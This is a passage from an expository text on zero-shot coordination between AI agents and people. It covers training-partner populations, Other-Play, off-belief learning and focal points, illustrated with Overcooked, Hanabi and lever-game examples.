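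Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, explicitly treat the distribution of training partners as a prior and note that designers often neglect it. A policy that is optimal for one fixed distribution, such as equal weight on every partner, is not guaranteed to perform well under any other.

This prior differs from the one in CHAI, the cognitive model of the previous section, in two ways. First, the designer chooses it, and Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that picking partners by hand introduces the researcher's biases. Second, it stays the same unless the designer retrains the agent. An agent in CHAI updates its expectations about the community with every person it meets, whereas a population-trained agent with memory may learn about its current user but starts with the same expectations for each new one, which in the terms used for CHAI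 is no pooling with a ready-made prior.

The third difference, probably the most serious, is that the set contains strategies that reinforcement learning easily produces, and people play differently. Self-play agents in Overcooked often use one pot and ignore the other, as Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021) point out in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*. Such an agent waits for soup from its usual pot while the human fills the other one. People also stand still a lot, which fully trained self-play agents rarely do. A habit that no training partner has gets a prior probability of zero, which no evidence can raise under Bayes' rule. A neural network may still cope with such a habit by luck. Partners modelled on recordings of real players can supply some of the missing habits.

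Adding partners helps more than training longer with the same ones, much as CHAI would predict. *Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agent via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared sets of 15, 30 and 45 partners while holding total training time constant, and agents performed better with unseen partners as the set grew. They performed worse when the training partners all came from one part of the range of possible behaviour.

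### When nine partners in ten agree

Coordination Ring is a loop, so two chefs must agree on a direction. When Zhang and colleagues put self-play agents in the bottom left corner with an onion, some set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. Suppose a designer has ten such partners, nine of which go clockwise, while people are split evenly.

Let a game have time for four deliveries. If the agent commits to a direction and the partner goes the same way, they make all four. If the partner goes the other way, they jam and make none. The agent can also wait to see which way the partner goes and then follow, which costs one delivery and leaves three. Average deliveries are then:

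| Partners | Commit to clockwise | Wait and follow |
|---|---|---|
| Ten training partners, weighted equally | 3.6 | 3 |
| People, split evenly | 2 | 3 |
| Two conventions, weighted equally | 2 | 3 |
| People, 80% clockwise | 3.2 | 3 |

Training with the ten partners teaches the agent to commit, because committing yields 3.6 deliveries with them and waiting yields 3. With people, the agent then makes 2 deliveries, a third fewer than it could have made by waiting, and this shortfall does not show up in the training score.

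If the designer instead gives each convention half the weight, the lone anticlockwise partner appears in half the games and each of the others in one game out of eighteen. Committing without waiting then yields only 2 deliveries in training, so the agent learns to wait and makes 3 with everyone. Reweighting helps only because the agent can wait and watch its partner. If it had to choose blindly, it would make 2 deliveries with people whatever the weights.

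To do this, the designer has to know which partners share a convention. A rough test is to pair the partners with one another and count any two that coordinate well as one. Zhao and colleagues instead use an automatic method that draws partners more often if the agent does badly with them. They rank partners from easiest (1) to hardest ($n$) and draw each in proportion to its rank raised to a power $\beta$. In the example, $\beta = 1$ raises the anticlockwise partner's share from 10% to 18%, and committing still scores higher than waiting (3.27 against 3). With $\beta = 2$ its share is 26%, and committing scores slightly lower than waiting (2.96 against 3). Once the agent has learned to wait, though, that partner is no longer hard and loses its extra weight.

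Villin and colleagues go further and let an adversary choose the partners' weights during training, so the agent prepares for the worst mix of those partners. In the example, this also leads the agent to wait, because waiting guarantees 3 deliveries and committing guarantees none.

Equal weights guard against a wrong guess about which convention people follow, though people may not be evenly split. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, trained an agent on eight Coordination Ring conventions and then classified the play of 25 people who partnered it. Twenty mostly followed one convention, three followed another and two a third. This is weak evidence about people in general, because the agent may have steered its partners towards the convention it favoured. In the example, equal weights would lower the score by 0.2 deliveries per game if 80% of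 people went clockwise, but raise it by one if people were evenly split. A designer who doesn't know how people are distributed should therefore probably use equal weights.

### Making partners differ

Changing the weights on training partners can't help with a convention that none of them follows. Fictitious Co-Play left it to chance whether training with different random seeds would produce different conventions, and researchers soon began to reward differences between partners directly.

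Zhao and colleagues did this in 2021 with Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP). Each partner earns the task reward plus a bonus for making the population as a whole unpredictable:

$$R(s_t, a_t) + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}\big(\bar\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big), \qquad \bar\pi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i$$

$\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bonus. But a pair of partners in which one always goes left and the other always goes right earns the same bonus as a pair who each choose at random. The resulting populations did contain some noise, including an agent that threw onions into random spots.

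Different actions may also amount to the same convention. Two chefs can walk different routes to the pot without affecting anyone else. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, therefore measured difference by whether partners could work together. Their method, LIPO, trains each agent to score well with its own copy and badly with the other agents in the set. Sarkar and colleagues built CoMeDi on the same idea, but trained the partners one after another. Partner $n$ maximises

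$$J(\pi_n, \pi_n) - \alpha\, J(\pi_n, \pi^*) + \beta\, J_M(\pi_n, \pi^*)$$

where $\pi^*$ is whichever earlier partner it gets along with best, and $J_M$ is explained below. In a small test game with many compatible ways to reach one outcome and a single incompatible way to reach another, a method that rewarded different actions typically found more versions of the first outcome. CoMeDi consistently found the second.

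Rewarding incompatibility also rewards sabotage. An agent can put a plate in a strange place at the start of a game, see whether its partner picks it up, and deliberately play badly if the partner doesn't. It then scores well with its copy and badly with everyone else, even though its way of cooking may not be new. The $J_M$ term is meant to prevent this. In these "mixed-play" games, the two players' moves are drawn at random from self-play and from play with $\pi^*$ until some random moment. From then on, the agent plays with its copy and has to score well. A partner that ignored the plate earlier in the game may therefore still turn out to be the agent's copy. In a game where two players on a short line try to land on the same spot, agents trained without mixed-play deliberately stepped off the line in 16% of games with the earlier partner, while agents trained with it never did.

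In the study with 25 people, the CoMeDi agent scored 3.68 on average in Coordination Ring. The same method without mixed-play scored 2.48 and self-play scored 2.08, while an expert human partner scored 3.25.

Even without sabotage, the most incompatible set of partners may not be the most useful. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) gives an example where agents can meet in any of four corners. A set with one partner for each corner scores $36 - 48\alpha$ on LIPO's objective. A set with two partners for each of only two corners scores $40 - 40\alpha$, which is higher for every positive $\alpha$, so the objective favors leaving out half the conventions.

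A newer method gets variety from obstacles. In State-Blocked Coordination, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, pick a situation from past play and penalise partners for getting near it. A partner that must avoid a certain square finds another way to do the job, and a different square gives a different partner. The agent itself never learns which squares are off limits. It plays the ordinary game, half the time with its own copy and half the time with one of these detouring partners. In a task where four agents must reach four different goals, there are 24 ways to share out the goals. Fictitious Co-Play agents from separate runs scored 236 together, and State-Blocked agents scored 957 out of a possible 990 or so. The average cross-play scores in Overcooked were:

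| | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 107 | 166 | 227 | 140 |
| MEP | 83 | 143 | 205 | 43 |
| State-Blocked Coordination | 168 | 316 | 256 | 160 |

In a study with 40 people, the method's agent also came first in all five kitchens, and people collided with it less than with any other agent. Kang and colleagues tuned the method's settings separately for each environment, which may explain some of the lead.

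Language models can also generate training partners. In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to describe many styles of play, such as a chef who only carries onions to the pot, and then to write each style as a program. They aimed for differences that a person would recognise as strategies. They tested the resulting agents with scripted partners, not with people.

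### Varying the kitchen

All these methods keep the task fixed and vary the partner. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) varies the task instead. It trains a single agent to play with a copy of itself in a different kitchen each game, using a generator that can produce about $10^{17}$ kitchens. An agent that always cooks in one kitchen can memorise a route, but one that gets a new kitchen every game has to learn what onions and pots are for. It also encounters many more situations, so a new partner is less likely to lead it into an unfamiliar one.

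The first test used an open grid where two agents must step onto two different squares. Ordinary self-play agents settle on something like "red goes up, blue goes down" and fail with partners from other training runs. Agents trained with random positions scored 0.93 with unfamiliar partners on a layout they had never seen, where perfect play would score 0.955.

Eighty people played Overcooked with AI agents in one of two kitchens, Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. The Cross-Environment Cooperation agent had not trained in either kitchen, but it scored higher with people than Fictitious Co-Play agents trained in the test kitchen. It scored lower than E3T, a self-play method that also trains in the test kitchen, with a partly random partner. People still rated it more adaptable and less frustrating than E3T, perhaps because it was better at getting out of their way.

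Its advantage over varied partners is less certain. In the tests by Kang and colleagues, it scored lower than Fictitious Co-Play in cross-play in three of four kitchens, including 52 against 107 in Counter Circuit.

In a foraging task, varying only the environment did not prepare agents well for new partners. Two agents see two goals on a grid and earn a reward only when both stand on the same goal. Zhang and colleagues varied the goal positions during training, and the Cross-Environment Cooperation agents handled new positions well with familiar partners. When both the positions and the partners were new, they earned only about half the reward of agents that had also trained with varied partners.

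The likely reason is that a convention can be a general rule. "Go to the higher goal" and "go to the goal nearer the left wall" both work wherever the goals are, as long as the partner is a copy that follows the same rule. Training on new layouts forces an agent to learn a rule of this kind, but separate training runs can learn different rules. When two agents need different squares, random positions often make one division of labour obviously shorter, so the layout determines who goes where. Consistent with this, when Jha and colleagues added a second pair of squares with equal reward, the score with strangers fell from 0.93 to 0.40, though the task had also become harder in general.

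Combining both kinds of variety worked badly at first. When Jha and colleagues trained an agent across kitchens with a partner that acted randomly half the time, its score in the five standard kitchens dropped from 131 to 28. They blamed the extra noise and suspected that the agent needed a larger network and more training.

Zhang and colleagues later got it to work with Cross-Environment Co-Play. They trained six self-play agents across generated kitchens and kept early, middle and late copies of each. They then froze these copies and trained a new agent with them as partners, again across generated kitchens. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what the partner does next. Cross-play scores clearly fell when they removed this prediction task.

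Seventy-three people each played one short game with each of six agents, in random order, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The agents were Cross-Environment Co-Play, Fictitious Co-Play, MEP, CoMeDi, Cross-Environment Cooperation and PACE, which earns a reward for identifying its partner. Cross-Environment Co-Play had a significantly higher average return with people than every other agent, although four of the other five had trained in the test kitchen and it had not. People also rated it the most adaptable, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way. This is the strongest evidence so far for varying both partners and environments, but nobody has yet compared Cross-Environment Co-Play with State-Blocked Coordination.

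### Signs of a bad population

Averaging scores over partners hides gaps in coverage. Teiletche and colleagues instead looked at each agent's score with the scripted partner it did worst with. In Overcooked, this score was 0 for self-play and Fictitious Co-Play, 2 for MEP, 11 for CoMeDi and 31 for an agent trained on their language-model partners. The last score had a standard deviation of 45 between runs, so some of those agents must have had a gap too.

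Measures of how much partners' actions differ are a poor substitute for this test. When Zhang and colleagues compared populations on such a measure, CoMeDi's averaged 0.43 and their own 0.30, yet training with theirs produced an agent that worked better with people. The measure is more useful for spotting duplicates. In Forced Coordination, the two most similar MEP partners differed by 0.005, so one of them added almost nothing.

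The opposite mistake is to fill the set with partners that nobody could work with. Weak partners are useful, as the untrained copies in Fictitious Co-Play showed, but only if a good teammate can still achieve something alongside them. Kang and colleagues found that blocking states at random sometimes cut partners off from the plates or ingredients. Their method steers the choice away from such essential states, and without that step the Counter Circuit score fell from 168 to 119. A designer can find unworkable partners by training a separate best response to each one, then drop any with whom even the best response scores almost nothing.

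Worst-case training makes the problem worse. If one partner always brings the score to zero, every policy has the same worst case and the agent has nothing to learn from it. Villin and colleagues propose using regret instead, which is the gap between the agent's score with a partner and the highest score any agent could have achieved with that partner. Regret is then zero for a partner with whom no agent can score. *ROTATE* (2025) generates new partners by searching for high regret, but still restricts the search to competent ones.

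Finally, the agent may learn an average policy that suits none of its partners. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) warns that training one agent against a whole population tends to produce a fixed generalist. The CoMeDi-trained agent in the tests by Teiletche and colleagues looks like an example, because putting onions in pots made up 68% of the jobs it completed, averaged over four quite different partners. A designer can test for this by letting the agent observe different partners, then putting it in the same situation with each and checking whether its actions change. In the ring kitchen, an agent that waits makes three deliveries with every partner and never makes four. That is reasonable in the first game with a stranger, but an agent that still waits in the fifth game with the same person has learned a poor average policy.

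## Removing arbitrary conventions by training with symmetries

Training with varied partners prepares an agent for many conventions, in the hope that a stranger will follow one of them. Another approach is to stop the agent from adopting arbitrary conventions. The best-known method for this is Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues proposed for strict zero-shot coordination.

### The lever game, worked through

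In the lever game described earlier, nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9, but only if both players pull the same one. Two players who each pick one of the nine at random match one time in nine, so their expected reward is 1/9, or about 0.11.

Now suppose that each player pulls the tenth lever with probability $p$ and otherwise picks at random from the nine. The expected reward is

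$$0.9\,p^2 + \frac{(1-p)^2}{9}$$

This is 0.11 at $p = 0$ and 0.9 at $p = 1$. The curve bends upwards, so its maximum is at one of the two ends, and two players without shared labels do best by always pulling the tenth lever. Choosing evenly among all ten levers earns only 0.099.

### The objective and the algorithm

The nine levers are interchangeable, and Other-Play needs a formal definition of that idea. A symmetry $\phi$ is a one-to-one relabelling of states, actions and observations that preserves how the task unfolds, what the agents see and what they earn:

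$$T(\phi(s') \mid \phi(s), \phi(a)) = T(s' \mid s, a)$$

$$O(\phi(o) \mid \phi(s), \phi(a)) = O(o \mid s, a)$$

$$R(\phi(s'), \phi(a), \phi(s)) = R(s', a, s)$$

Here $T$ gives the probability of the next state, $O$ the probability of an observation and $R$ the reward. In a square room with a goal in the middle, swapping left and right is a symmetry if we also swap the actions "move left" and "move right". The lever game has $9! = 362{,}880$ symmetries, one for each way of rearranging the nine levers that give the same reward.

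A relabelled policy $\phi(\pi)$ does under the new labels what $\pi$ did under the old ones. Other-Play looks for

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\,[\,J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\,]$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of all symmetries, each equally likely, and $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' parts of the policy. This is a best response in which the partners are relabelled copies of the agent itself. A policy of always pulling one particular lever that pays 1 scores 0.11 on this objective, because the relabelled copies are spread evenly over all nine. Relabelling does not affect the tenth lever, so always pulling it scores 0.9.

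The algorithm is a small change to self-play. At the start of each training game, the program draws a random symmetry for each agent separately. It uses that symmetry to relabel everything the agent sees, and translates the agent's actions back into the game's original labels.

In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours, so one agent may see a red card where its partner sees a blue one. A private code such as "a red hint means play your newest card" stops working, because the partner may see the hint as blue. Codes based on rank can still work, because cards must be played in rank order, so a 1 is not interchangeable with a 5.

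### Why both designers would choose it

Hu and colleagues treat the choice of learning method as a game between designers. Without labels, no method can favour a policy over a relabelled version of it, so every version is equally likely to come out of training. In effect, each designer fields an even mixture of all the versions, $\pi_\Phi$. Other-Play maximises exactly the score that two such mixtures earn together:

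$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\, J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1, \phi_2}\, J(\phi_1(\pi^1), \phi_1(\phi_2(\pi^2))) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1, \phi_2}\, J(\phi_1(\pi^1), \phi_2(\pi^2)) = J(\pi_\Phi^1, \pi_\Phi^2)$$

The first step holds because relabelling both players in the same way leaves their score unchanged. The second step holds because one symmetry followed by another is also a symmetry, and every symmetry comes up equally often. Two designers who both use Other-Play therefore get the highest score available to them, and neither can gain by being the only one to switch methods.

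The argument rests on five assumptions:

- Labels carry no shared meaning. If both players could see that one lever was red and the others grey, they could meet there and earn 1.
- The designers know the task's symmetries beforehand.
- Both players face the same task and know it. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* drops this assumption in a game with three levers, where each player sees a different, distorted version of the payoffs.
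- The partner's designer also uses Other-Play.
- All the best solutions to the objective are compatible with one another.

Hu and colleagues left the last assumption implicit, and it turned out to be false in some games.

### Other-Play in Hanabi

The Hanabi experiments used twelve agents per training method, covering four network designs with three random seeds each. Some agents also had to predict whether each of their own cards was playable, safe to discard or unknown. The average scores, out of 25, were:

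| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play greatly improved cross-play scores while barely lowering self-play scores, although card prediction alone improved cross-play slightly more. One Other-Play agent that did badly in cross-play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours does not disrupt this convention because it treats all colours alike, but no stranger would guess it.

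Training on shuffled colours also doesn't guarantee that an agent treats them alike. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, built the symmetry into the network instead. Their "symmetrizer" runs the network once for each relabelling of the input, translates each output back, and averages the results:

$$S(\psi)(x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} K_g^{-1}\, \psi(L_g x)$$

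Here $\psi$ is the original network, $G$ is a group of symmetries, $L_g$ relabels the input, and $K_g^{-1}$ translates the output back. The resulting network is equivariant, meaning that relabeling its input changes its actions only by the corresponding relabeling.

The symmetrizer also works on agents that have finished training. It raised the cross-play score of Other-Play agents from 15.32 to 16.48 using only 10 of Hanabi's 120 colour symmetries. It would not have changed a fully equivariant agent, so Other-Play had not removed every colour-based convention. However, averaging an agent's very different responses to different colours can produce nearly random play.

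Hu and colleagues also ran a preliminary trial with 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent, in random order. Both agents faced the same 20 decks, with a different person each time. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 decks, tied on 2 and lost on 3 (p = 0.004).

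These averages are inflated because the researchers let teams keep their points after a third misplay, which normally reduces the score to zero. Teams made a third misplay in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their seed, so good cross-play between near-identical agents is evidently a poor guide to how an agent will do with people.

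### When several solutions survive

Treutlein and colleagues found a game with only two levers in which Other-Play fails. The players each pull a lever twice, gaining 1 for a match and losing 1 for a mismatch, and each sees the other's first choice before the second round. The levers are identical, so the players can match only by chance in the first round. If they do match, that lever gives them a shared reference point for coordinating in the second round. But they can coordinate in two ways, by both repeating their first choice or by both switching.

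Both policies are optimal under Other-Play, with an expected total of 0.5:

- The first round averages 0.
- Half the time the players matched, and they gain 1 in the second round.
- Half the time they did not match, and they choose at random again, for an average of 0.

However, if a repeater meets a switcher, a match in the first round guarantees a mismatch in the second, and the expected total is −0.5. Relabelling the levers cannot turn a repeater into a switcher, so Other-Play does not require the two to be compatible. A third lever would remove the problem, because after a match the other two levers would be indistinguishable and repeating would be the only sure way to match again.

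Treutlein and colleagues defined the label-free coordination game to analyse such cases. Each designer receives a randomly relabelled copy of the task and trains a policy for all the players on it. The game then takes one player from each designer, translates their policies back into the original labels and pairs them. The best learning method is the one with the highest expected score when every designer uses it. If Other-Play sometimes produces repeaters and sometimes switchers, it is not the best method.

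Treutlein and colleagues solved this problem by adding a tie-break. Each designer trains several Other-Play policies, uses an agreed function that ignores labels to give each policy a number, and keeps the policy with the highest number. In the experiments, the function was a neural network with random weights that all the designers generated from the same seed. With up to 32 policies to choose from, cross-play scores came close to the optimum. They also proved that Other-Play with tie-breaking is optimal in the label-free game.

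They were nevertheless dissatisfied with it, because designers who can agree on an arbitrary scoring function could just as well agree on a lever. They concluded that the label-free game does not capture the purpose of zero-shot coordination. In their alternative, designers may share high-level ideas but not seeds, parameters or code. They concede that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

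Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether Other-Play tolerates such differences in implementation in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* They built 22 versions that varied in details such as network type and learning-rate schedule, and kept the 11 that played competently. In Yokai, a recent alternative to Hanabi, agents from different versions averaged 4.85 together, compared with 4.89 for agents from the same version. The small gap is reassuring, but one team wrote all the versions, and independent teams would probably differ in more ways. The test also covered only one game and one underlying learning algorithm.

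### Learning which conventions are interchangeable

Other-Play needs a list of symmetries, and designers rarely have one for a realistic task. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the definition of a symmetry so that an agent can learn them. An expected return symmetry is a relabelling that turns every optimal self-play policy into another optimal self-play policy. It need not preserve how the task unfolds. Suppose two players can earn 1 immediately by both choosing one action, or earn the same total through a different sequence of steps by both choosing another. Swapping the two actions changes the course of the game, so it is not an ordinary symmetry, but it turns one optimal convention into the other.

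The method has three steps:

1. Train several policies in ordinary self-play and freeze them. Each must sometimes take actions other than its favourite, so that the next step also covers situations that perfect play would never reach.
2. Search for relabellings $\phi$ under which the frozen policies still score highly, by maximising the average of $J(\phi(\pi))$.
3. Train a new policy with Other-Play, using the best of these relabellings in place of the known symmetries.

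In Hanabi, five agents each learned their own set of 11 relabellings. They averaged 21.64 in cross-play, compared with 8.61 for agents that used Other-Play with all 120 colour symmetries and 4.02 for agents trained with ordinary self-play. All three groups scored about 24 in self-play.

The result in OvercookedV2, the kitchen game with hidden information, is less encouraging. Cross-play rose from 6.7 to 15.8, but self-play fell from 162 to 28. The agents were more consistent across partners mainly because they had become bad at the task. The method also fails in the two-round, two-lever game, because no relabelling of actions and observations turns repeating into switching.

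### Reading actions without assuming a convention

A rule such as "any colour hint means play your fifth card" would be harmless if the partner took every hint literally. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, train agents to do this by separating how an agent interprets the past from how it plans for the future. When the agent works out what it cannot see, it assumes that all past actions came from a fixed base policy $\pi_0$. When it chooses an action, it assumes that everyone will follow the new policy $\pi_1$ from then on. The value of its position is then

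$$V(h_i) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid h_i, \pi_0)\; W(h, \pi_1)$$

where $h_i$ is what agent $i$ has seen and done, and $h$ is a full history including everything hidden. $P(h \mid h_i, \pi_0)$ is the probability of that history if everyone had been following $\pi_0$, and $W(h, \pi_1)$ is the reward to expect from there if everyone follows $\pi_1$.

Usually $\pi_0$ acts at random. If a random player hints that a card is green, the card is green, but the hint is no evidence that it is worth playing. The level 1 agent therefore relies only on literal information, much like the literal listener in the Rational Speech Act framework. The level 2 agent uses the level 1 policy as its base, so it assumes that past actions had a purpose. If a partner passes up an apparently good move, the level 2 agent infers that the partner probably knows something the agent doesn't. Level 3 builds on level 2, and so on.

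A guessing game shows why an agent needs different assumptions about its partner's past and future actions. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light at no loss, give up 5 points to let Bob see the pet, or end the game for 1 point. Self-play agents use the light to signal which pet it is, so they earn 10 points with some strangers and lose 10 with others. An agent trained as a best response to a random partner ends the game at once, because a random Bob would not use the information. The level 1 agent lets Bob see the pet and earns 5 points with everyone, because it doesn't treat the light as a signal but still expects Bob to act sensibly.

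Each level has a unique solution. Beliefs depend only on $\pi_0$, which is fixed, so there is one best way to play the last move in any situation, then the move before it, and so on back to the start. A small, fixed amount of randomness in choosing actions settles any ties. Two designers who start from the same $\pi_0$ and use the same amount of randomness should therefore get the same agent, without having to know any symmetries.

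This proof applies only to games where players take turns. If two people choose a restaurant simultaneously, there are no past actions to interpret, so off-belief learning is no different from self-play. A designer can put simultaneous moves in an artificial order, but the order may change the result.

Hu and colleagues also paired their Hanabi agents with three unfamiliar partners. One, the clone, was trained on games from an online platform to imitate human players. The other two were a rank bot, which signalled playable cards mainly by rank, and a colour bot, which signalled them mainly by colour.

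| Agent | Cross-play | With the clone | With the rank bot | With the colour bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 21.77 | 8.55 | 22.81 | 4.05 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.85 | 13.56 | 10.83 | 13.21 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.24 | 16.03 | 15.99 | 18.74 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 23.76 | 16.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 |

Other-Play does well with the rank bot because the rank bot is itself an Other-Play agent. It scores only 4.05 with the colour bot, so it does have a convention, though not one that favours a particular colour. Level 1 scores almost 21 in cross-play without any conventions. Higher levels bring conventions back, and these suit some unfamiliar partners better than others. Moving from level 1 to level 2 improves the score with every partner, but moving from level 2 to level 4 raises it by 3 with the colour bot and lowers it by 1.5 with the rank bot.

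### More randomness in training

A simple change to ordinary self-play now beats all these methods in Hanabi cross-play. Many learning algorithms give agents a small bonus for keeping their actions random, to encourage exploration. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) raised the weight on this bonus from 0.01 to 0.05. After training, each agent took its most probable action. Cross-play scores in two-player Hanabi rose from 15.45 to 24.45, compared with 24.30 for off-belief agents trained for the same study. One training run took over 40 hours, compared with more than 240 for off-belief learning.

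This happens because a large enough bonus leaves only one policy that training can converge to. That policy must treat symmetric options alike, since otherwise training could also converge to its mirror image. Forkel and colleagues proved this for an idealised case in which the policy is a table with an entry for every possible history and training follows the exact gradient.

The method fails when a good solution needs a reliable partner. In a version of the guessing game where showing Bob the pet carries a penalty of 8, the agent earns 2 in total if it shows him the pet and he guesses correctly. An agent that trains with a very random Bob learns not to rely on him to guess correctly, so it ends the game for a reward of 1. In Yokai, self-play and cross-play scores matched only when agents had become too random to learn the game. A designer should still try a larger bonus before anything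 more complicated, and measure cross-play at each setting.

### When the partner is a person

The proofs guarantee, at best, that agents built in the same way will be compatible. People are not relabelled copies of the agent, and they do share labels. Suppose that a proportion $q$ of people pull the first lever in the row, which pays 1, while a proportion $r$ work out that they should pull the one that pays 0.9. The agent should pull the first lever whenever $q > 0.9\,r$. An Other-Play agent never will, because its training treats that lever as interchangeable with the other eight that pay 1. The method removes whatever people find salient along with the conventions that are arbitrary.

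Dizdarević and colleagues compared several agents in two-player Hanabi using human proxies, which are programs trained on records of human play:

| Agent | Mean score with the proxies | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 |
| The proxies themselves | 22.76 | 23 |

Other-Play's mean is well below its median, which suggests that many games went well but a substantial minority went very badly. Off-belief learning scores within two points of the proxies without using any human data. It probably gets this close because its starting assumptions also hold for people. When someone calls a card green, it is green, and most hints have a purpose. The proxies come from a single online community with its own family of conventions, so the ranking might change with casual players.

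Hu and colleagues note that people, unlike their agents, discard cards predictably, adapt to each other, and form conventions during a game. An off-belief agent interprets the tenth hint using the same $\pi_0$ as the first, even if the previous nine have made it obvious that the partner means something else.

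## Using what people find salient

In the lever game, a person who has to match a stranger may well pull the first lever in the row. Such an option is a focal point, one that people choose because it stands out to them, even though the payoffs do not favour it. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Two people who will win a prize if they call the same side of a coin usually both call heads, although tails would work as well. Two people who must meet in Paris but have not agreed on a place might both try the Eiffel Tower.

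### How people match a stranger

People use labels deliberately when they try to coordinate. In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) asked some people simply to name something and others to name the same thing as an unseen partner. Those who were trying to match agreed more often, so people don't agree on "heads" only because most of them would say it anyway.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 301 people in the United States. Each person answered 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour. Two randomly chosen people gave the same answer 14% of the time when any valid answer would do, and 31% when they could earn a bonus for matching. The share of people who named the letter A rose from 42% to 73% with the matching bonus. When the bonus was for giving different answers, agreement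 fell to 4%.

Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, tried to find out how people do this. In Amsterdam and Nottingham, they gave people 14 multiple-choice questions under one of three instructions: pick any option, guess what another participant would choose, or coordinate with a partner. We can score agreement as the chance that two people chose the same option, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice scores about 1, and if there are five options, complete agreement scores 5. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, give these averages for the human data:

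| | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Nottingham | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |

### Two theories of focal points

Cognitive hierarchy theory explains coordination through levels of reasoning. A level 0 player picks whatever comes to mind. A level 1 player predicts what level 0 players will pick and picks the same, and players at higher levels predict the choices of those below them. In this theory, all coordination starts from what people would pick without thinking about a partner, so people trying to coordinate should choose much the same things as people guessing what others picked.

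According to the theory of team reasoning, each player looks for a rule that would serve both players well if both followed it. This rule may lead them to an option that few people would pick for its own sake, such as the odd one out.

In the lever game, the two theories can predict different choices. If the first lever comes to mind, players at every level will pull it. A team reasoner would also accept "pull the first lever", which pays 1 if both players follow it, but "pull the last lever" and "pull the middle one" are just as good. Someone who doubts that a stranger would choose the same rule has a reason to pull the lever that pays 0.9, because only one lever pays that amount.

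One of the two experiments by Bardsley and colleagues strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. In the Amsterdam experiment, people on average agreed far more when coordinating than when guessing, which suggests that they were doing more than predicting each other's picks. In the Nottingham experiment, the two averages were closer.

Under a simpler theory, each player picks the option with the highest average payoff, assuming that the other player chooses completely at random. Such a player would never pull the 0.9 lever, because it would earn 0.09 on average, while any other lever would earn 0.1. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, designed new games to distinguish this theory from team reasoning, and the results contradicted the simpler theory.

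A designer doesn't have to decide between the theories, but does need data from people who are trying to match someone. What people pick on their own can be a poor guide to what they choose when they need to match. In the American experiment, 11% of people named November when they were free to name any month, and 36% named it when they had to match someone else's answer.

### The levers with labels

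As before, $q$ is the share of people who pull the first lever and $r$ the share who pull the one that pays 0.9, and the agent should pull the first lever when $q > 0.9\,r$. Here are two possible groups of people, with the agent's average reward for each choice:

| | $q$ | $r$ | Agent pulls the first lever | Agent pulls the 0.9 lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
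| Group B | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

An Other-Play agent always pulls the 0.9 lever, which is the right choice with group B but loses a third of the possible reward with group A. The most popular lever is not always the best choice. If $r$ is 0.50 and $q$ is 0.46, more people pull the 0.9 lever, but the agent still does slightly better by pulling the first one.

The same calculation works in any game where the players only need to match. The agent multiplies each option's payoff by the share of people who choose it, then picks the option with the highest result. Ignoring labels amounts to assuming that people divide evenly among options with equal payoffs.

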